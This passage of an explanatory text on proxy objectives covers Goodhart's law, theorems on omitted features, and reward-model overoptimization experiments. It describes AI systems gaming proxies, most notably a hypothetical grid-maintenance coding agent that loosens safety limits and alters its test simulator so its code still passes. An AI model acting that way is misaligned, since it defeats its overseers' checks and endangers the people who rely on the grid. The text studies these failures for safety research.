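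Researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six versions of reinforcement learning. Every trained model had a lower effective number of strategies than it started with, but the losses were modest. The smaller model kept between 84% and 99.9% of its effective number, and the larger one between 86% and 96%. One method, GTPO, drove the average entropy per token close to zero, yet both models kept about 85% of their effective number. This is possible because a long answer can consist almost entirely of predictable tokens and still branch at a few important points.

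Across the six methods, the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. This is partly because wrong answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, so some of the fall in entropy came from making fewer errors. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once per method and used a single model family, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

The loss of strategies matters most when many attempts are allowed. After GTPO training, the smaller model solved 61.0% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt each, up from 48.6%. With 64 attempts, its success rate fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe this pattern of better single attempts and worse repeated ones as a frequent result of training on checkable answers. However, four of the other five methods slightly improved the smaller model's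 success rate over 64 attempts.

A model that always gives the same correct solution is less useful to a mathematician looking for a new approach, but it is still correct, so the loss of alternatives is not in itself a proxy failure. Cui and colleagues chose checkable problems "to avoid reward hacking", the exploitation of flaws in a reward. Their results show how readily training removes alternatives even when the reward is good.

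Restoring variety doesn't repair a bad proxy, either. If inverse probability scaling worked perfectly in the office, it would choose each option in proportion to its proxy score:

| Option | Probability | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Targeted testing | 28% | 20 |
| Partial closure | 34% | 30 |
| Full closure | 38% | −60 |

The average true value is about −7, which is far better than the −60 of a collapsed policy, but residents would still be better off if the office did nothing.

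### Drift towards one quantity without further training

Language models can also narrow their behaviour during a single long task, when they are not being trained. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple management tasks. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on every task. At every step, the model received the full history of its actions and rewards and replied with one or two numbers.

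In the first task, the model had to keep a bodily level near a target, as an animal does with its temperature or blood sugar. The second task had two such levels. In the third, the model harvested a resource that grew back. In the fourth, it allocated up to 10 units per step between two stocks. Both stocks had diminishing returns and there was a penalty for imbalance between them, so the best policy was a compromise.

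In the tasks with target levels, each unit consumed earned 1 point, but a level 11 units above its target reduced the score by 110 points at every step. The models received a separate score for each objective, so the penalty was visible to them.

Some runs went well throughout. In many others, a model behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then either pushed one quantity far beyond its target, sometimes by increasing amounts, or focused on one objective and neglected the other even as the penalties grew.

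The corner theorem can't explain this, because the rewards favoured moderation and balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also say it isn't true specification gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective, because the models lost points by acting this way. They suspect the models were copying their own earlier actions instead of learning from the consequences. A model that has raised a number a few times in a row may continue the pattern.

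They identified the patterns partly by reading the logs, and both models are small and date from 2024, so we can't infer from the results how often current models do this. The results still show that a well-balanced objective doesn't guarantee balanced behaviour over a long task.

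## What an incomplete objective does to the things it leaves out

Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, pointed out that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables, and compared it to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. Russell was contributing to an online discussion of Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014).

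In the health office example, wages, schooling and hospital appointments are variables of this kind. Full closure harmed all three, but only because of the invented figures. Russell's remark suggests we should expect such losses in general, and later work has formalised it as a theorem.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of features, such as health, income and leisure. Their model makes four main assumptions:

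- **True value:** people want more of every feature, other things being equal.
- **Shared resources:** every feature costs something, and the total cost can't exceed a fixed limit.
- **Lower bounds:** each feature has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- **Proxy:** the objective rises with each feature it counts, but it counts only some of them.

The system may take any route through the affordable states, as long as its proxy score approaches the highest possible value. The theorem states that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. The proof is short:

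1. Suppose the system has settled on a state with the highest possible proxy score, but an omitted feature, say schooling, is still above its minimum.
2. Reduce schooling slightly. This frees some resources and leaves the proxy score unchanged.
3. Spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy score goes up.
4. The original state therefore didn't have the highest possible score, which contradicts the first step.

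This also settles which extreme Russell's variables go to. Because more of any feature uses up resources, the omitted ones go to the bottom.

The argument depends mostly on the model's assumption that every feature always uses some of the available resources. If schooling used no resources that could reduce infections, the system would gain nothing by cutting it and might leave it alone. If closing schools kept nurses at home with their children, so that infections rose, the system would have a reason to keep some schools open. The assumption rules out both cases. In practice, the features most at risk are those that compete with the objective for money, time or space.

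True value doesn't appear in the proof, so the theorem can't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it "may not even be suboptimal". Neth points out that an advantage of this generality is that the theorem also applies when people care about one feature but measure another because the two usually go together. Both features can rise while resources are plentiful. Once resources run out, more of the measured feature means less of the other, and the correlation that justified the proxy disappears.

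Economic theory describes a similar pattern in employment. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI systems trained with a reward model. It notes that developers have an advantage over most employers because they can examine how the reward model responds to each aspect of quality and predict which aspects will suffer.

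The same paper argues that the problem gets worse as AI systems get more tools, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than developers can write tests. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. How much this matters depends on how many of those combinations raise a concern that existing tests would miss.

### A worked example with two features

Neth illustrates the theorem with a world that has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y. The proxy counts only x, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty. Neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

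2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state within the resource limit has about 3.32 of each feature, for a true value of 6.64. The state that maximises the proxy has no beauty and about 4.25 of happiness, so its true value is 4.25.

Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each feature, which leaves some resources unused. The system could take many routes from there, and in the one below it uses up the spare resources before taking any from beauty.

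| Stage | Happiness (proxy score) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All beauty given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, and giving up the last adds 0.08. A person would refuse both trades, but the system accepts any trade that adds to happiness. If it had to leave beauty at 3, it would stop at the second row, and all of its gains would be real. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the gains are real whenever the proxy values the counted features correctly and the omitted ones stay fixed. Neth replies that features are hard to hold constant if nobody can measure them.

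Whether people end up worse off also depends on the starting point. A world that starts with 2 units of each feature has a true value of 4, so the same final state, worth 4.25, is a slight improvement, even though beauty still falls to zero, as the theorem requires. People would have done far better with a balanced state, but if the only alternative was to do nothing, they have no reason to regret switching the system on.

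The main example in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

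In an invented example, revenue and engagement quality each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can fall below zero. If the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality, true value rises from 16 to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a feature's *sensitivity*, the true value added by spending one more unit of resources on it. At the start, a unit adds seven times as much value when spent on revenue as when spent on diversity. By the time revenue has reached 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, a unit adds seven times as much value when spent on diversity. Diminishing returns favour a compromise when the objective counts both features, but when it omits one, each further unit moved to the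 counted feature adds less value there and loses more value from the omitted one.

### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a second theorem, which does concern true value and relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. This condition ignores the lower bounds on features and requires that, for any level of true value, the states worth at least that much and within the resource limit form a closed region of limited size. Roughly, a world that changes far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or falls below the chosen level of true value.

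The theorem states that Compactness holds exactly when leaving something out can reduce true value without limit. Whichever features the proxy omits, optimisation eventually takes true value to or below any level we name if one of them can fall far enough. In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero. The system would push it to −10 to gain less than 0.1 units of happiness, and true value would end at about −5.7.

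Neth's earlier example, in which the true value is x + 2y and the two goods share a budget of 5, does not meet the condition. A state with x = −4 and y = 4 is worth 4, and so is one with x = −16 and y = 10. Both are within the budget, and x can keep falling and y rising in this way forever without lowering the true value. This fits the earlier finding that a proxy counting only y does no harm in this example.

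Neth raises two objections to using Compactness as an account of when proxies fail:

- **It is too weak.** The theorem says what would happen if an omitted feature could fall far enough, and it may not be able to. The world that starts with 2 units of each feature satisfies Compactness, yet maximising the proxy improves it, because beauty can't go below zero. If beauty could fall to about −0.3, people would end up worse off than they started.
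- **It is too strong.** Compactness can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than zero, for example, then every affordable state is worth at least zero, and without lower bounds on features those states extend without end.

To illustrate the second objection, Neth rescales true value so that it always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks all states as before. The system makes the same choices and people rank the results the same way, so the proxy still fails, but Compactness no longer holds. A condition that depends on the scale we use to express value can't be what makes proxies fail. Compactness is also a demanding assumption, since there are independent reasons to prefer bounded values, which avoid some paradoxes in decisions under uncertainty.

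### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements that both account for the real lower bounds. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires every best feasible state to have at least one omitted feature above its minimum. The office with square-root returns met this condition. Optimising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it can't reach a best state under this condition.

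Actual Balance requires some omitted feature to be above its minimum now, and the present state of the world to be better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but not the other way round.

| Condition | What it establishes | Starting from 3 units of each | Starting from 2 units of each |
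|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Losses would be unlimited if omitted features could fall without limit | Holds | Holds |
| Minimal Balance | The proxy misses the best outcome | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | The proxy ends up worse than the starting point | Holds | Fails |

Only Actual Balance distinguishes the two starting points. Neth also measures the size of each failure. The *ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible outcome and the proxy's outcome, about 2.40 in this example. It is also the most it would be worth giving up to discover the true goal and maximise that instead. The *actual proxy loss* is how much worse the proxy's outcome is than the starting point. It is 1.75 for the world that starts with 3 units of each feature and −0.25, a gain, for the one that starts with 2.

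The new conditions also require less precision about values. Minimal Balance requires only a judgement about which states are best, and Actual Balance only a ranking of states. A person could accept either without believing that value comes in exact quantities.

Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a good settlement wouldn't leave unrepresented people with nothing. He defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present state of the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications may gain from publishing slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for research with no significance at all.

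The first theorem shows that omitted features end at their minimum. Actual Balance is the condition that such states are worse than the present one, so assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is useful because it gives designers something to check. The health office could ask whether residents would accept the lowest possible level of schooling in return for any achievable fall in infections. If they wouldn't, and schooling competes with infection control for resources, the office shouldn't let a system maximise that proxy to its limit.

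These results don't establish how soon the harm occurs, because the model places few restrictions on the path the system takes. True value may rise for a long time before falling, or it may fall from the first step.

### Objectives that mention everything

Putting every feature into the objective may not be enough, because the objective must also trade them off at the right rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find a condition under which some proxies that count everything people care about can still be catastrophic.

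Happiness and beauty show how this can happen. Suppose the proxy now counts both features but gives happiness more weight than it deserves.

| Weight on happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At a weight of 19, the system treats beauty exactly as if the proxy had left it out. But the designers have a wide margin for error, since they could triple the weight on happiness by mistake and lose only about 6% of the best possible value. If returns were constant, as in the office's budget for testing and vaccination, a small error in the rates could move everything to one feature. Listing the features that matter is therefore most useful when their returns diminish quickly.

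An objective can also fail by rewarding something that matters only as a means to an end. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three situations: an ordinary one with no reward, an intermediate one with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal with a large reward. The system has to pass through the intermediate situation to reach the goal. It then returns to the ordinary one, where it usually has to wait a long time.

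Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the wait averages 100 steps. Repeating the full cycle earns 19 points about every 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. If the designers give the intermediate situation a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal, staying there forever earns 1 point per step on the proxy, while the full cycle earns about 0.21. The system therefore stays and never reaches the goal, even though the proxy still includes the goal at its full value. Its true reward is -1 per step, the worst result possible.

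Van Roy describes a 2017 case in which researchers trained a system to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward learned from people's choices between short stretches of play. The player has to climb a ladder to reach an important key, so people presumably preferred play that led up the ladder. The trained system climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped.

Another approach is to check the objective one outcome at a time. Cross and colleagues consider a training process that guarantees the system's values match people's values in all but a certain fraction of possible states. They call the system's values catastrophic if maximising them ever harder brings true value to its minimum, regardless of the starting point or optimisation method.

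Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The system assigns the same values to the first three but assigns 1 to the crash. A test that allows one disagreement in four would pass this system, which would then cause the crash. The researchers prove that such a failure is always possible when people consider no state perfect, unless the test allows no disagreements. With 20 switches, a system would have to match people's values for more than a million settings to pass a test that strict.

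The test can be more lenient if people give some states a perfect score of 1. Every method of optimisation then leads to the worst outcome only if the system's values are wrong about all of those states and about a bad one. These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a test, but not how often training would produce them. A system that had learned to avoid crashes at a thousand junctions would be unlikely to value a crash at the next one.

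### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a system about their preferences to make its objective safe. Their model uses a set of possible outcomes, each with a true reward between −1 and 1, rather than dividing the world into features. The proxy reward is fixed in advance and depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. The system then learns everything about how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

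To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two reference levels:

- **Contemporary value** is the best average true reward available from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designers' preferences. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
- **Primordial value** is the best average true reward available from a capable system that pursues an objective unrelated to what the designers want. A very capable robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the right pictures.

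They assume that the second level is close to zero and far below the first, contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls, on average, below a safety threshold between the two. This definition is broad because the threshold can be as high as contemporary value, in which case a system that left people only slightly worse off than before would count as catastrophic.

In the main example, an electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. Contemporary value is the value of the grid under its present human managers. The company would keep that value if the agent did nothing, and an agent acting at random would struggle to get any code change accepted.

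Suppose the agent's objective rewards it for fewer outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Recorded outages fall, but the risk of a disastrous blackout grows. The company could forbid both changes once it knew about them, just as Dantzig could limit his bouillon cubes. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix any one failure, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

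Their first theorem puts a number on this. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. To perform at or above the safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))].

V is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half the corresponding standard deviation of the true reward. The quantity p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed system could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face.

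The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence. It measures how much the proxy has to improve on the baseline, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome isn't enough if the system probably can't bring it about, so the objective needs a long list of alternatives.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and each belongs at random to one of a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The system will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To make that choice reliably better than the baseline, the designers must put enough information into the proxy to improve the top choice in each of the million groups.

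### Putting numbers into the theorem

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome in the coding example might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that the total would be prohibitive. We can use the formula to test how much this conclusion depends on the inputs.

With an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.33 bits, and the theorem requires about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. That is about the size of a small photograph, and many companies could supply that much information about their preferences.

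| Highest attainability | Baseline | Bits per alternative | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.33 | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 8.97 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 2.33 | 291 megabytes |
| 1 in a million billion | 0.01 | 2.33 | 291 terabytes |
| 1 in a million | 2 to the power of −8 trillion | 4 trillion | 500,000 terabytes |

All the rows use a threshold of 0.5. The requirement rises in proportion as attainability falls, but changes only slowly with the baseline. Making the baseline 10,000 times smaller, as in the second row, raises the requirement less than fourfold. Safe outcomes must be rarer than almost anything people ordinarily call rare for their rarity to push the requirement into terabytes, as in the last row.

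That isn't absurd for complete histories of everything a coding agent will observe, since almost all possible sequences of data are meaningless. But the designers need only enough information to pick out any one of the safe outcomes, and there may be very many. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to identify one, even if its full description ran to terabytes.

The theorem also gives only the minimum amount of information a safe proxy needs. A proxy that carries more than 290 kilobytes of information about people's preferences could still be dangerous, because the information might be about the wrong things. The theorem rules out a safe objective only when attainability is extremely low or safe outcomes are extremely rare, so the low figure in the first row doesn't show that a safe objective is easy to write.

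### The independence assumptions

Two of the theorem's assumptions may make the designers' task look harder than it is. The first is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so designers who learn the value of one outcome learn nothing about any other. An electricity company that objected to a blackout on Monday would have to object separately to one on Tuesday.

The second assumption is that the true rewards are independent of which outcomes the system can bring about. People built the grid and its safety systems to suit themselves, so we might expect the outcomes that are easy to bring about to be better than average. But a very capable system could also bring about outcomes far from anything people have built, and the assumption may be more reasonable for those.

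Marklund and colleagues recognise the first assumption as a limitation, and their second theorem relaxes it. They divide the outcomes into groups of similar ones. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, but different groups are still independent. A system that learns the reward of one blackout then knows the reward of every blackout of the same kind. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance that the system can bring about some outcome in the most attainable group.

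This could make a great difference or none. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the system can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them. If each policy's outcome is also certain, a group is no more attainable than any single outcome in it, and the requirement is as large as before.

Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real outcomes presumably lie between these cases. A storm that cuts off a region's power lines rules out many similar outcomes together, but a small change in the timing of a repair rules out very few.

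The amount of information the theorem requires therefore depends on how people's preferences group the possible outcomes. It requires very little if a few broad groups, such as "the grid runs with its safety limits intact", cover most of what matters and the system can nearly always achieve one of the good ones. It requires much more if safety depends on a great many unrelated details, most of which will prove unattainable. Marklund and colleagues leave intermediate forms of generalisation to future work.

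Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development. Their conclusion is more cautious about the systems themselves, because developers often stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising an outcome-based objective, though it may behave as if it were. The theorem assumes that a system fully optimises an objective that never changes. The paper also shows that a suitably limited system can do better than contemporary value even with very little information.

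## The four forms of Goodhart's law and how errors behave at high scores

A proxy can fail even when it includes everything that matters. Estimates contain random error, relationships learned from ordinary cases may not hold in other cases, and people can tamper with records. Scott Garrabrant sorted proxy failures into four forms, and Manheim and Garrabrant later described each with a simple model. The forms differ in how much damage they do and in whether they push a system towards extreme options.

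### The four forms in the health office

In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Options with very high scores tend to be both good and lucky, so the winner is usually worth less than its score. Suppose only infections matter and the health office pilots ten versions of partial closure. Each version actually avoids 50 infections, but the office's estimates have a standard deviation of 5, so the highest of the ten will be about 58 on average. The office picks that version and avoids only 50 infections. Decision theorists call this disappointment the optimiser's curse, but the office is no worse off than if it had picked any of the other nine.

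Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. It favours options with unreliable estimates, which may well include a drastic action that nobody has tried. It doesn't inherently favour extreme options, though, since a moderate plan can get a lucky score just as easily.

In the *extremal* form, a relationship that holds over ordinary options fails where the proxy is very high. The model behind the proxy may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to the start of a curve, or the relationship itself may change at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for, which changes the relationship between measured wind and damage at those speeds.

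The office's three milder options lie close to a straight line when true value is plotted against proxy score. Extending that line to full closure's proxy score of 55 predicts a true value of about 31, but the actual value is −60. This form of Goodhart's law causes harm only when the chosen option is extreme, and maximising selects an extreme option whenever the proxy keeps rising towards the limit.

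Both of these forms can occur when the office only selects among existing options. The *causal* form arises when it intervenes. Recorded infections depend on how many people are infected and how many tests the clinics carry out. Suppose there are 1,000 infections and the tests catch half of them. Halving the number of tests might cut the record from 500 to 250 without making anyone healthier. The causal form can drive this choice to an extreme. A system that could set the number of tests would reduce it to zero, because no infections would then be recorded.

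Reducing the number of tests interferes with a step between the goal and the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from setting the measure directly, as a teacher does by changing grades, and from acting on a shared cause of the goal and the measure. For example, a teacher may act on a shared cause by drilling students in exam technique, which may raise their scores on two tests but weaken the correlation between them.

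The *adversarial* form involves other people with their own goals. One variety is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. If the office paid clinics for low infection counts, the clinics could under-report. In the other variety, someone who knows which measure the office will use arranges for the measure's errors to favour their own interests, without any payment being offered.

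The effect of the adversarial form depends on what the other people want. Clinics that lose income under full closure would have a reason to under-report during a partial closure, which would make the milder measure look better. In the original example, these false reports would lead the office to choose the best option for residents.

### When a high score is still good news

The simplest way to study these errors is to write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option has a proxy score of m, its expected true value is

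E[G | M = m] = m / 2.

The goal and the error have the same distribution and add up to m, so each is expected to contribute m/2. If their variances differ, the goal's expected share of m is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). For example, if the error's standard deviation is half the goal's, the goal's expected share is 80%.

Selection therefore keeps raising the true value, however hard the system optimises. The best of 100 options by proxy score has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. With 10,000 options, these averages rise to 5.45 and 2.72. Selecting directly by true value from 10,000 options would give an average of 3.85, so using the proxy loses some of the benefit.

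If a proxy's error is independent of the true value, choosing by the proxy also can't do worse, on average, than choosing at random. A higher true value can only help an option clear a cut-off, so the options that clear it are on average at least as good as the whole menu. The −60 of full closure must therefore have another cause.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that 99 options in 100 have errors distributed as before, but one in 100 has an error with a standard deviation of 10.

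| Proxy score | Expected true value, all errors normal | Expected true value, one option in 100 with a large error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

An option that scores 4 is usually a good one with some luck, but an option that scores 8 nearly always has a large error, and its score gives almost no information about the goal. Someone who checked only options that score 4 or less would hardly notice a difference between the two columns.

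This mixture resembles a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A common example is a *power law*, in which the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the effect through the average amount by which an error exceeds a high bar, given that it clears the bar at all. For an exponential distribution, this excess is the same at every height. For a power law, it grows in proportion to the bar. Take a density that falls as the fourth power, where the excess is half the bar, and a goal that always lies between 0 and 1. If the cut-off for the proxy is 10:

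- An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. Its average error, if it gets in, is 15, and so is its average score.
- An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Its average error is then 13.5, which gives an average score of 14.5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it the strong form of Goodhart's law when the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so that the worse options tend to have higher scores. In their weak form, this correlation falls to about zero, so further optimisation is useless. They worked out which form occurs for several pairs of distributions of the goal and the error, assuming the two are independent.

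| Goal | Error | Correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero extremely slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Reaches zero and stays there |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thicker tail | Turns negative |

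The last two rows show that a heavy-tailed error isn't enough to cause trouble if the goal's tail is heavier still. Even when the two tails are identical, the symmetry argument applies and the expected goal is half the proxy score. An exceptionally high score then nearly always comes almost entirely from either the goal or the error, with equal probability.

In the third row, the expected goal rises at first, then falls back to the level it would have with no selection, but no lower. Heavy-tailed errors can also make a penalty on KL divergence ineffective.

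El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for power-law errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, which the office saw over its mild options, this limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't hold everywhere. In one of their examples where both tails are power laws, following it would mean stopping at one option in 256, but the correlation turns negative only at about one in four million.

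### Errors that depend on the goal

The goal can end up below its average only if the error depends on the goal. It does in the office example, where the option with the largest error is the worst for residents.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy whose error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so most checks would look reassuring. But the error's tail is thicker where the goal is lower. As the cut-off rises, the selected options therefore come increasingly from the worst levels, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

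They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true satisfaction score had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539. The simulation is deliberately crude, and the error comes from a single wrong number in the model of the user.

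Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and study two cases. They also judge the outcome mainly by the expected value of the goal, which changes some of the labels. The case with two normal distributions was very weak under the 2024 definitions but becomes benign, because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation fades. The bounded goal with a power-law error changes from strong to weak, because the goal stays below its maximum but doesn't fall to its minimum.

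In their first case, the goal and the error are both normal and may be correlated. If the goal has the larger variance, then for high cut-offs m

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b is that of the error and c is their covariance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the goal's share is 67% if the two are independent, 62% if c is 0.3 and 78% if c is −0.3. Dependence changes how fast the goal rises, but it still rises.

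The second case has an exponentially distributed goal and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal falls to zero, its minimum, which is the strong outcome. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected goal by 4 in one version and by 16 in another with a lighter tail. How the error depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is, although two cases don't establish a general theory.

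### Measuring the rise and fall

The practical question is which kind of error real reward models make. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early and influential measurement at OpenAI. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. They called it the gold model, and its scores counted as the truth. The experiment then went as follows:

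1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
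4. They scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores closely followed two formulas:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it still fit when they checked it with 60,000.

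If α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula (values invented for illustration), the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws, so best-of-n can pass the peak fairly easily. The gain would disappear completely only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws, far too many to be practical.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

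Gao and colleagues used the four forms to interpret the curves. If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Because it fell, they think most of the decline is extremal. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They link the extremal form to β and the regressional form to α. They expected no adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

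Developers can pause a reinforcement learning run to train a new reward model on fresh comparisons. The formulas suggest that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing a run into k rounds this way raises the final gold score by βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds brings the same gain. This fits a later finding by Wolf and colleagues, described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns.

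The main limitation is that the gold model is also a reward model. The experiment measures how far a proxy differs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model differs from what people want.

### What later experiments found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

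σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is here the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

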